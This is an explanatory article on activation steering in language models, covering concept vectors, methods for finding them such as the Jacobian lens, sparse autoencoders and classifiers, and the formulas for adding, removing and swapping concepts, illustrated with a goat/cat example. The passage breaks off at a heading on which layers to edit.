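# Activation steering by editing concept vectors in language models

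## What it means to edit a concept inside a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The edit affects only that run and leaves the trained model unchanged. Some patterns in those numbers seem to represent concepts, such as a country, an animal or a mood. A researcher who has found the pattern for a concept can weaken it, strengthen it or replace it with another, then let the model continue and examine the output. People do this to control a model's tone or topic, or to learn which internal quantities an answer depends on.

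The prompt "The bearded, horned farm animal that climbs steep rocks eats mostly" describes a goat without using the word. In a clean run (one with no edit), a competent model would continue with something like "grass". It would probably have identified the animal as a goat along the way, though "farm animal" alone might be enough to suggest "grass". Partway through another run, a researcher could replace whatever represents "goat" inside the model with whatever represents "cat". The prompt would still describe horns and a beard, but if the later steps work from the internal concept, the model should now continue with "meat". Goats and cats are a convenient pair because they differ in many ways that are easy to ask about. This example is hypothetical, but published experiments have used other pairs, such as spider and ant.

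### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters, and gives each token a position in a row. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues edited in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), each vector has 1,600 numbers. The numbers at one layer and one position are called an activation. The running vector at a position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream.

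Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*), and the multi-layer perceptron processes information within a position. Both matter in the goat example. The prompt ends on the token "mostly", which has nothing to do with animals, so attention has to bring information about horns, farms and rocks from earlier positions before anything at the last position can depend on the concept of a goat.

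At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. By the last layer, it holds the model's prediction for the next token, according to Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To read out this prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to each score and dividing each result by the total. In a vocabulary of three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The most probable token is called the top-1 answer. To generate longer text, the model adds a token to the sequence and computes the next one.

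A change to an activation can affect only later layers, at the same position and at positions further right. An edit that removes "goat" after the model has computed "grass" as its prediction is therefore too late to change that prediction.

### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), the sum is 3 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine similarity is 0.6. Projection measures how far one arrow extends along the direction of another. The arrow (3, 4) extends 3 units along (1, 0), so its projection is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 4). Doubling (3, 4)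 to (6, 8) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine similarity.

If (1, 0) were the concept vector for "goat", one could read the activation (3, 4) as three units of goat plus something else, and an edit could remove the three units without changing the rest. This reading relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which every feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its feature. The hypothesis allows the model to compute those amounts nonlinearly, for example when it gets an amount of goat from "bearded" and "horned", and Elhage and colleagues think it almost certainly does.

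A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, but a model that can write about many subjects needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem in very small networks trained on artificial data. When they gave a network five features and two dimensions, and all five features were present most of the time, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra features at oblique angles, which they call superposition. This works because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues note that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

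Mathematical results suggest that a model could store far more features than it has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) suppose that a model has m features, that at most k of them are active at once, and that a simple linear reading, similar to a projection, must recover each one to within a small error. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, so for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With a nonlinear reading, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough, but they show that a linear reading cannot reduce the k² factor by much.

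Editing one concept can damage another when their vectors overlap. If the goat vector is still (1, 0) and the cat vector is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is exactly five units of cat and no goat, yet its projection onto the goat vector is 3. A researcher who mistook that 3 for goat and subtracted it would damage the cat. Garg and colleagues point to a way around this, using "cat" and "happy" as their example. The vector that reads a concept need not be the vector that represents it. Here, the reading vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for a unit of goat and 0 for any amount of cat.

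The overlaps don't seem to be random either. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, with features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake close to it. Goat and cat presumably have a fair amount in common too, since both are domestic mammals.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that overwhelming empirical evidence supports the idea that language models represent concepts as directions, but warns that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other things that happen to occur in them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Counterexamples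 cannot disprove the weak form, that some features are linear directions, because it doesn't specify which ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a place inside it, a feature and a set of test inputs.

One case they review shows why this matters. Researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation, to recover the board from a small network that predicts moves in the game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent, so the information was there in a linear form, but under a description the researchers had not tried first. It is therefore sensible to treat "there is a goat direction at this layer" as a working hypothesis and check it each time.

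Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation has formed from the claim that later computation uses it, which people often conflate. Even a probe that reads "goat" perfectly would support only the first claim, because a model could carry a readable trace of "goat" that plays no part in producing "grass". To test the second, one has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

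### Three outcomes that can look like success

If the output changes after the researcher makes the edit, any of three things could have happened. The table applies them to the invented example, with several questions about the same unnamed animal.

| The unnamed animal... | Clean run | The edit promotes the word "cat" | The edit changes one answer | The edit replaces the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
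| eats mostly | grass | cat | meat | meat |
| has young called | kids | cat | kids | kittens |
| makes a sound called a | bleat | cat | bleat | meow |
| has this many legs | 4 | cat | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, the model produces "cat" more often, whether or not it fits. This is the easiest effect to get, and for some purposes it is the one people want. When Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, over 90 percent of the continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without the edit. The edit controlled the topic well, but this result is not evidence that the model mistook one thing for another.

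An edit can also change the answer to a question to fit the new concept. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top answer was "8". When they swapped the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant", the top answer became "6". The edit did more than make the model output the word "ant", and the model seems to have used information about ants to get the new answer. But the ant vector might itself contain a little of "6", so the edit could have promoted that answer directly, without any later step treating the animal as an ant. One question isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

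Testing the same edit on several questions gives better evidence that it changes a concept rather than inserting an answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports using one edit to replace "France" with "China" inside the model for questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". It is hard to see how one vector could contain four unrelated answers and produce the right one for each question. The simpler explanation is that several later computations use the same representation of the country, and that the edit replaced it.

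The four answers support a shared format for "France", but the model need not store it in a single place. The researchers made the exchange at every token position and across a band of layers, so it could have reached several copies at once, as long as they all lay along the same direction. Anthropic therefore goes a bit too far in saying that a single edit could have changed one answer at most if each kind of question drew on its own stored version of "France". France is also a favourable case, since in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange produced the right answer in only a little over half of the trials at its stronger setting.

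Only the third outcome suggests that the concept itself has changed, and the evidence is stronger when the questions have less in common. The row about legs can reveal whether the edit also changed something it shouldn't have. Goats and cats both have four legs, so a clean replacement should leave that answer unchanged.

### A short history

Doing arithmetic on meanings is older than today's models. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to "Queen", though their search excluded the three input words. These were fixed vectors for single words, with no running model to edit. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) edited a running model in *Plug and Play Language Models*. They used a small classifier for a topic or sentiment to determine which way to push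 GPT-2's activations, usually in three to ten small steps for every new token, while the weights stayed fixed. Activation Addition, introduced by Turner and colleagues in 2023, takes much less computation. It computes a vector once, from the difference between two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it during the run. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time. Forcing the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a high value made the model bring the bridge into every output, according to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024). All of these edits to running models targeted topic, tone or sentiment. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues edited an intermediate step in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the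 state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", but when they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The spider and France exchanges followed in July 2026, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a method that supplies a vector for every token in the vocabulary.

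## Finding a vector that stands for the concept

To replace "goat" with "cat" inside a model, a researcher needs a vector for each concept. The model's directions aren't labeled, so the researcher has to find the right ones from how the activations behave. Some methods compare activations on prompts that involve goats with activations on prompts that don't. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions, and the researcher then looks for one that represents "goat". The Jacobian lens starts from the model's output and calculates which direction makes the word "goat" more likely.

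### Differences between prompts

The cheapest method is to run the model on two prompts and subtract. Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced, does this at one chosen layer:

v = h(positive prompt) − h(negative prompt)

Here h stands for the activations at that layer. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens and subtract position by position, so the result is a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position. For one of their wedding vectors, they subtract the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The method needs two runs of the model and no training.

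Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's cancels only what the two prompts share. "Goat" minus "cat" removes what the animals have in common, such as being domestic mammals, and leaves horns, hooves and the association with farms. "Goat" minus "tractor" removes some of the association with farms and leaves the animal features. Neither vector captures the whole concept of a goat, although the first may suit replacing a goat with a cat. A single pair also leaves unrelated meanings in the vector. For example, "goat" is slang for the greatest player in a sport, and "cat" has no similar meaning to cancel it.

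Averaging over more prompts helps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}", recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts:

v(goat) = h(goat) − mean of h over the other concepts

If the activation for "goat" were (5, 2) and the mean for the other concepts were (5, 0), the concept vector would be (0, 2). The 5 might encode that the model is about to answer a request for information, which is true of every prompt in the set.

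This recipe still uses one phrasing per concept. For their two-hop questions, whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate concept, the researchers instead averaged over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the mean over all the concepts. For "goat", one prompt might mention a beard and ask about diet, while another mentions a type of cheese and asks about the young. The clues and answers vary, so they should mostly average out.

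A mean difference vector mixes different components. In the "Tell me about" vectors, a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance lay in the J-space component, the part that a few Jacobian lens vectors can rebuild. Yet this component produced most of the effect when the researchers edited what the model reported.

### Classifiers and the Recursive Feature Machine

A classifier learns from labelled examples which activations come from goat prompts. Linear and logistic regression both give each number in the activation a weight, and the concept vector is the list of weights divided by its length:

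score = w · x + b, and v = w / |w|

The classifier can give little weight to numbers that vary for unrelated reasons, which a plain average cannot do. But it learns a vector for reading the concept, which can be a poor vector to add. In the earlier example, "goat" was (1, 0), "cat" was (0.6, 0.8), and the vector that read "goat" without interference from "cat" was (1, −0.75). Adding that reading vector to an activation would add about 1.6 units of "goat" and subtract about 0.9 units of "cat". Subtracting "cat" might be welcome here, but with thousands of overlapping concepts, it would be hard to know what else the edit had removed.

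A linear classifier also assumes that the score rises steadily in one direction. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption by using a Recursive Feature Machine, an iterative method that fits a curved function and then extracts a straight direction from it. *Science* published the study in February 2026, according to MIT News.

It first predicts the label of an activation z from its similarity to the labelled activations x₁, x₂ and so on:

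f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + α₂K(z, x₂) + …, where K(z, x) = exp(−distance(z, x) / L)

Similarity K falls as distance grows, L sets how fast it falls, and the machine chooses the α values so that f reproduces the labels. It then calculates the gradient g of f at each example, which is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and averages the products of each gradient with itself:

M = average of g gᵀ

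M is a square matrix that shows which directions the prediction depends on. In the next round, the machine measures distance as √((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)), so differences along influential directions count more. After a few rounds, the machine uses the top eigenvector of M as the concept vector. This is the direction along which the score has the largest average squared slope.

The method doesn't average the gradients because the average can miss the direction with the strongest influence. For example, if the gradients at two examples are (2, 1) and (−2, 1), their average is (0, 1). The table M for these gradients has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the direction with the strongest influence. But moving along (1, 0) raises the score at one example and lowers it at the other, so editing with a direction that is excellent for detecting the concept would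 not always add more of it. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to work out which way along it leads to "goat".

Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and the labels could be graded, like the ratings in product reviews. The Recursive Feature Machine, which fits a curved function, was a better detector than logistic regression in one test but slightly worse in another. On a benchmark of made-up statements, using the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression was right 92.8 percent of the time and the Recursive Feature Machine 91.6 percent. When they applied directions learned from questions and answers to a more general set, the Recursive Feature Machine reached 82.0 percent and logistic regression 71.0 percent.

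### How prompts and token positions contaminate a vector

All of these methods require choosing prompts and a token from which to take the activation. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that both choices matter a great deal. They used the same benchmark of 512 concepts as Beaglehole and colleagues, which covers fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and "topophiles", people who love a particular place.

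The researchers started from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked the model for its thoughts on each one. To get a vector for the fear of marriage, they began half of the prompts with an instruction to personify someone afraid of marriage, then trained a Recursive Feature Machine to tell the two halves apart. Every prompt ended in the same four tokens from the chat format: a marker that opens the header of the reply, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. None of these tokens has anything to do with marriage, so any trace of the fear in their activations must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

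The table gives the percentage of concepts that Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer in Llama 3.1 8B with vectors taken from each token. The last row is for a method that chooses the token separately at each layer.

| Token | Moods | Fears | Topophiles | Experts | Personas | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 72.5 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 36.3 | 46.4 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 78.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
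| Closing marker | 99.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 96.9 | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 99.0 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 78.2 |

With the same model and prompts, computing the vector from activations two tokens later reduces the share of steerable fears from about three quarters to about a tenth, but increases the share of steerable moods. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar trend with mean differences and with linear and logistic regression, so the effect is not specific to the Recursive Feature Machine. Failing to steer a concept from one position is therefore weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

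To fix this, they choose, at each layer, the token that attends most to the added instruction. This raises the average from 49.3 percent with the closing marker, the earlier study's choice, to 78.2 percent. Part of that gain doesn't depend on attention, since using the opening marker everywhere would give 61.3 percent. They also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the instruction, but this worked less well. They suspect that such changes can have other causes. For instance, an extra instruction moves every later token further along in the sequence, which alone alters the activations.

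The labels are another source of contamination. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of an instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes, followed by either "What is your greatest fear?" or "What color is the sky?" The fear should affect the first answer much more than the second. If both prompts are labeled 1, the classifier has to rely on something they share, which could be just the presence of an instruction. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction, and kept 0 for prompts without an instruction. With these soft labels, they could steer more than 90 percent of the concepts. Attention is only a rough guide to how active a concept is, and the main evidence for using it is that the resulting vectors work better.

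These tests counted steering as successful if the model's responses fitted the concept. That shows control over a theme or persona, but the tests didn't check whether a chain of reasoning had changed its subject. The lesson about prompts should still apply to "goat". If every goat prompt begins with "Imagine a goat" and the comparison prompts don't begin with "Imagine", the vector will partly represent imagining. "Imagine a tractor" would be a better comparison.

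### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder avoids choosing a contrast in advance. It rebuilds an activation x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

An encoder calculates the amounts a from x, and training adjusts the directions d to keep both the error and the number of active terms small. If a₇₀₁ is high whenever the text is about goats and close to zero otherwise, then d₇₀₁ is the concept vector for "goat". The researcher identifies each feature's concept after training by looking at which texts activate it.

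*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with 131,072 directions for Llama 3.1 8B. An autoencoder can find features that have no one-word name, but training it takes a lot of activations and computing, and it covers only one location in one model. It may also split a concept such as "goat" across several features, so that editing any one of them changes only part of the concept. Zhao and colleagues add that the training objective rewards rebuilding activations accurately from few features, which doesn't show how important a feature is to the model.

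They used the autoencoder as a filter for the simpler methods. They compared each feature's average activity on positive and negative examples, kept the features that differed most, rebuilt the activations from those features, and calculated the concept vector from the rebuilt activations. On six complex behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the best filtered mean difference beat the plain one in five cases. For sycophancy, success rose from 16 to 26 percent. Filtering helped linear classifiers in four cases and hurt them in two.

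These gains are less secure than they look, because Zhao and colleagues tested only 50 prompts per behaviour, so a single prompt changes the result by two percentage points. They also compared the best of four filter settings with a single baseline each time. A second experiment supports their explanation more directly. When they added back increasing amounts of the discarded features, success generally fell, as expected if those features were noise.

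### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers built the Jacobian lens to find which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. It doesn't need prompts about goats or a trained dictionary of features.

Let x be the residual stream at some layer and position, and let y be the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. A small change δ in x passes through the remaining layers and changes y by approximately

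change in y ≈ (∂y/∂x) δ

The table ∂y/∂x is the Jacobian. It has a row for every number in y and a column for every number in x, and each entry is the rate at which one number in y changes with one number in x. It is a linear approximation of the remaining layers, so it is accurate only for small changes. It also applies to only one prompt and one pair of positions.

The next step is to average:

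J = average of ∂y/∂x over prompts, positions of x, and positions of y at or after x

The researchers computed one table J for each layer, using 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each from text like the model's training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured y one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The last step brings in words. The unembedding matrix W has one row, w, for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling that the model applies just before it, the final score for "goat" is w(goat) · y. Putting Jx in place of y gives w(goat) · Jx, so the direction at the earlier layer that raises this score is

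v(goat) = Jᵀ w(goat)

The vector for "goat" is the row for that token in the product WJ. The same calculation gives a vector for every other token. To read an activation x, one calculates W norm(Jx), where norm is the model's own rescaling, and applies softmax to get a ranked list of words.

The most important step is averaging across prompts, which can cancel effects that depend on context. Suppose an activation has two numbers. In one prompt, adding 1 to the first number raises the score of "goat" by 1, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 2. In another prompt, the effects are 1 and −2. Separately, the prompts give the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) for "goat", and their average is (1, 0). The second number has the larger effect in both prompts, but that effect cancels out because its sign depends on the context.

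Averaging the Jacobian over many passages is meant to separate a concept that the model is ready to say from one that it happens to be saying in a particular prompt. If the goat prompt ended in "is called a", the representation of a goat would immediately make "goat" more likely. With the ending "eats mostly", it makes "grass" more likely. A Jacobian from either prompt alone would mix the concept with its role in that sentence. Over a thousand unrelated passages, few of which are about what animals eat, the link to "grass" should mostly disappear, while the tendency to bring up "goat" when there is an opening for it recurs across passages. The passages needn't mention goats, because the Jacobian measures what a small push would do. Including later positions in the average also means that a concept can count even when the model is not about to name it.

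Anthropic's researchers tested this reading of the lens by adding the vector for "lightning" throughout a user's message that asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The model named lightning when it reported the thought, but the edit did not make it write the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they split the length of Jv into three factors:

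|Jv| = average size of the effect × consistency across later positions × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. The lens favours the topic of a document because it has a similar effect at many later positions, while word type changes from token to token, so its effects mostly cancel out. One example of an inconsistent context is a prompt with the rule "today is opposite day", which changes what other concepts do. None of the factors depends on how much of the activation's variance lies along v, which fits Anthropic's finding that the J-space component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations.

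Ostrow and colleagues also caution that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show large differences in four open models. In the toy case above, neither prompt had (1, 0) as its own direction for "goat". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise: sort each layer's activations into eight clusters and average the Jacobian within each. The vector from the standard lens is a good candidate for what the model uses in general, but only an edit can show whether it matters in a given prompt.

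The lens turns out to be closely related to the difference between means. Let g(x) be the probability that the model will say "goat", and suppose that activations follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how the numbers vary together. A result known as Stein's lemma then states that

average gradient of g = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is nearly what the Jacobian lens calculates. The right side is the average activation in contexts that lead to "goat", relative to the overall mean, with less weight on directions in which activations generally vary a lot. Yan, Ding and colleagues analyse the lens as the best linear approximation to the rest of the network in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026). Ostrow and colleagues object that this analysis relies on the Gaussian version of the lemma. Real activations are far from Gaussian,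 with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Still, the connection seems to hold fairly well in practice. Vectors that Anthropic's researchers built from covariance-corrected means did about as well as Jacobian lens vectors in swaps of single-token concepts.

### The Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses compared

Two older lenses also give a vector for every token. The logit lens leaves out J and uses w(goat), which assumes that every layer represents "goat" with the same direction as the final layer. The tuned lens learns a table A and a constant vector c for each layer so that Ax + c predicts the model's final output as well as possible.

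Anthropic's researchers compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the researchers checked how high each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and word associations, and large on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, planned rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost none of the concepts on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

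To test whether the model computes with these directions, the researchers also removed each lens's vector for the intermediate concept from the activations. They measured the change in output probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. On two-hop questions, removing the Jacobian lens vector changed the output roughly twice as much as removing either of the others. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also produced the matching top-1 answer substantially more often with the Jacobian lens, in models of three sizes.

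The order reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens predicted it best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network, behind even the logit lens. The tuned lens does well because its training rewards any signal that correlates with the final output, whether or not the model uses that signal to produce it. On a question whose intermediate steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", the tuned lens already ranked "red" first 38 percent of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens still showed "Mars" in later layers. A researcher who wants the model to reason about another planet needs the direction for "Mars" while later layers still use it, so an early prediction of "red" is of little use.

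In the early layers, the tuned lens is even less useful for editing. The researchers found that its table A did almost nothing there, and that it predicted better because of the constant c. Without c, the tuned and logit lenses gave nearly identical readouts in those layers. The constant is the same for every input, so it can improve predictions by favouring common tokens, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the activation that could be edited.

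All of these comparisons come from the inventors of the Jacobian lens, on Anthropic's own models. There is little outside evidence, and most of it concerns reading. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" became visible with the logit lens only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the Italian model Minerva-7B and concluded that the Jacobian is mainly useful for reading rather than editing. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found the hidden content in four prompts where the logit lens missed it, and the reverse never happened. But the editing test had only 25 prompts, 18 from one category, too few to confirm or overturn Anthropic's result.

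The lens is fairly robust to how it is built. In Anthropic's tests, a lens built from ten prompts beat the other two lenses, and adding the other 990 improved it modestly. Holding the attention patterns fixed while calculating the Jacobian sometimes gave vectors with a stronger effect on the output.

The method also has limits. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are mostly noise. It has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". One token can also cover several concepts, so the vector for "kid" would have to represent both young goats and children.

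### Which method for which purpose

The Jacobian lens is the best first choice for swapping "goat" and "cat" in a chain of reasoning, provided that both words are single tokens and the edit is made in the middle layers. It produces both vectors from the same calculation and doesn't need prompts about animals, whose other content might get into the vectors. Averaging activations over varied prompts is a good second method. It takes more work per concept but is prone to different errors, so if both kinds of vector change "kids" to "kittens", the result is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

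One word seldom describes a mood, persona or writing style, so labelled prompts and a classifier suit these concepts better. The figures from Davarmanesh and colleagues are a strong reason to try several token positions before giving up on a concept. A single pair of prompts is enough to check quickly whether a topic responds to steering.

A sparse autoencoder is most useful when the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for, or when the property has no convenient name. Using one is much easier to justify if someone has already trained it for the model. The logit lens requires no fitting, so it is an option when even fitting a Jacobian is too much work. It works reasonably well in later layers, though by then the model may have finished using the concept that the researcher wants to change.

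## Making the edit: formula, layers, positions and strength

Once the researcher has vectors for "goat" and "cat", the edit takes a few lines of code. The researcher attaches a small function, usually called a hook, to a layer of the model. Each time the layer runs, the hook receives the activation and returns a changed version, which the later layers then use.

### Adding, removing and swapping

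The simplest edit adds the concept vector v to the activation h:

h ← h + αv

A positive α adds the concept, and a negative α subtracts it. The amount is the same whatever h contains, so *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026), which applies this edit to models that output actions, calls it open-loop. The edit can overshoot because it doesn't adjust for how strong the feature already is.

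To remove a concept, one subtracts the projection of the activation onto its vector:

h ← h − β(h · v)v / |v|²

With β = 1, the edit removes the activation's entire component along v. Here the amount removed does depend on the activation. It is large if the activation extends far along "goat" and zero if the activation is at right angles to it. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out that values of β between 0 and 1 weaken the concept, while β = 2 reverses it, turning 3 units along v into −3. Reversing "goat" doesn't give "cat", so β = 2 is useful for switching between the two concepts only if v is a contrast between them.

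The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses both vectors:

V = [v_goat v_cat]

c = V†h

h ← h + αV(σ(c) − c)

The matrix V has the two vectors as its columns. Its pseudoinverse, V†, equals (VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ as long as the vectors point along different lines. Multiplying h by V† gives the amounts of "goat" and "cat" that best approximate h when combined. The function σ swaps these amounts. At α = 1, the edited activation has the swapped amounts, and the part of it perpendicular to both vectors is unchanged.

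The last line can also be written as

h ← h + α(c_goat − c_cat)(v_cat − v_goat)

which makes two properties of the swap easier to see. It always moves the activation along the line from "goat" to "cat", and the distance depends on how much more "goat" than "cat" there is. If an activation contains neither, the swap does nothing. If it contains more "cat" than "goat", the swap runs backwards and turns the cat into a goat.

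V can have more than two columns, so an edit can swap several pairs of vectors at once. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with the Chinese for "big", but the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in its middle layers. Anthropic's researchers swapped the vectors of these two English words with those of "long" and "longer", and the answer became the Chinese for "long". One could likewise swap "goat" and "goats" with "cat" and "cats".

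### A worked example

Suppose activations have three numbers. As before, let "goat" and "cat" overlap:

goat = (1, 0, 0) and cat = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The activation contains 3 units of goat, half a unit of cat, and something unrelated in the third place:

h = 3·goat + 0.5·cat + (0, 0, 2) = (3.3, 0.4, 2)

The first step of the swap recovers the amounts of "goat" and "cat" in h. The inner products of h with the two vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, which are too high, especially for "cat", because the vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for this. Its first row is (1, −0.75, 0), the same vector used to measure "goat" without interference from "cat" in the earlier example, and its second row is (0, 1.25, 0). Multiplying the pseudoinverse by h gives the correct amounts, c = (3, 0.5).

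Exchanging the entries gives (0.5, 3), so σ(c) − c = (−2.5, 2.5). The edit therefore removes 2.5 units of goat and adds 2.5 units of cat:

h + V(−2.5, 2.5) = (3.3, 0.4, 2) + (−1, 2, 0) = (2.3, 2.4, 2)

The table compares this with the other edits.

| Edit | New activation | Amounts of goat and cat | Inner products with goat and cat | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.3, 0.4, 2) | 3 and 0.5 | 3.3 and 2.3 | 3.9 |
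| Add 2.5·cat | (4.8, 2.4, 2) | 3 and 3 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Remove the projection on goat | (0, 0.4, 2) | −0.3 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Swap, α = 1 | (2.3, 2.4, 2) | 0.5 and 3 | 2.3 and 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Swap, α = 2 | (1.3, 4.4, 2) | −2 and 5.5 | 1.3 and 4.3 | 5.0 |

Adding cat also raised the inner product with goat from 3.3 to 4.8, because the vectors overlap. A later layer that reads both concepts with plain inner products would now get equally strong signals for goat and cat. Removing the projection onto goat subtracts 3.3 units of goat when only 3 were present, and the inner product with cat falls from 2.3 to 0.32. Subtracting the 3 units found by the pseudoinverse would avoid removing too much.

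The swap at α = 1 exchanges the two inner products exactly, leaves the third number at 2, and preserves the length of the activation. The exchange and the preserved length both depend on the two concept vectors having the same length, which makes the swap a mirror reflection along the line from goat to cat. If the goat vector were twice as long as the cat vector, a unit of goat would be a bigger change than a unit of cat, so it makes sense to scale them to the same length first.

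At α = 2, the edit overshoots an even swap and leaves the goat coefficient at −2. It isn't obvious how a later layer would process a negative coefficient, but the stronger setting changed more answers in Anthropic's tests. This may be because the lens vectors capture only part of each concept, which a stronger edit could compensate for.

Anthropic's paper may use α in two different ways, so anyone reproducing the method needs to check which one they are using. The results section describes doubling both the amounts subtracted and added, as in the formula above. The methods section can be read as multiplying the exchanged amounts by α, which in this example would leave 1 unit of goat and 6 of cat.

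### Which layers to edit

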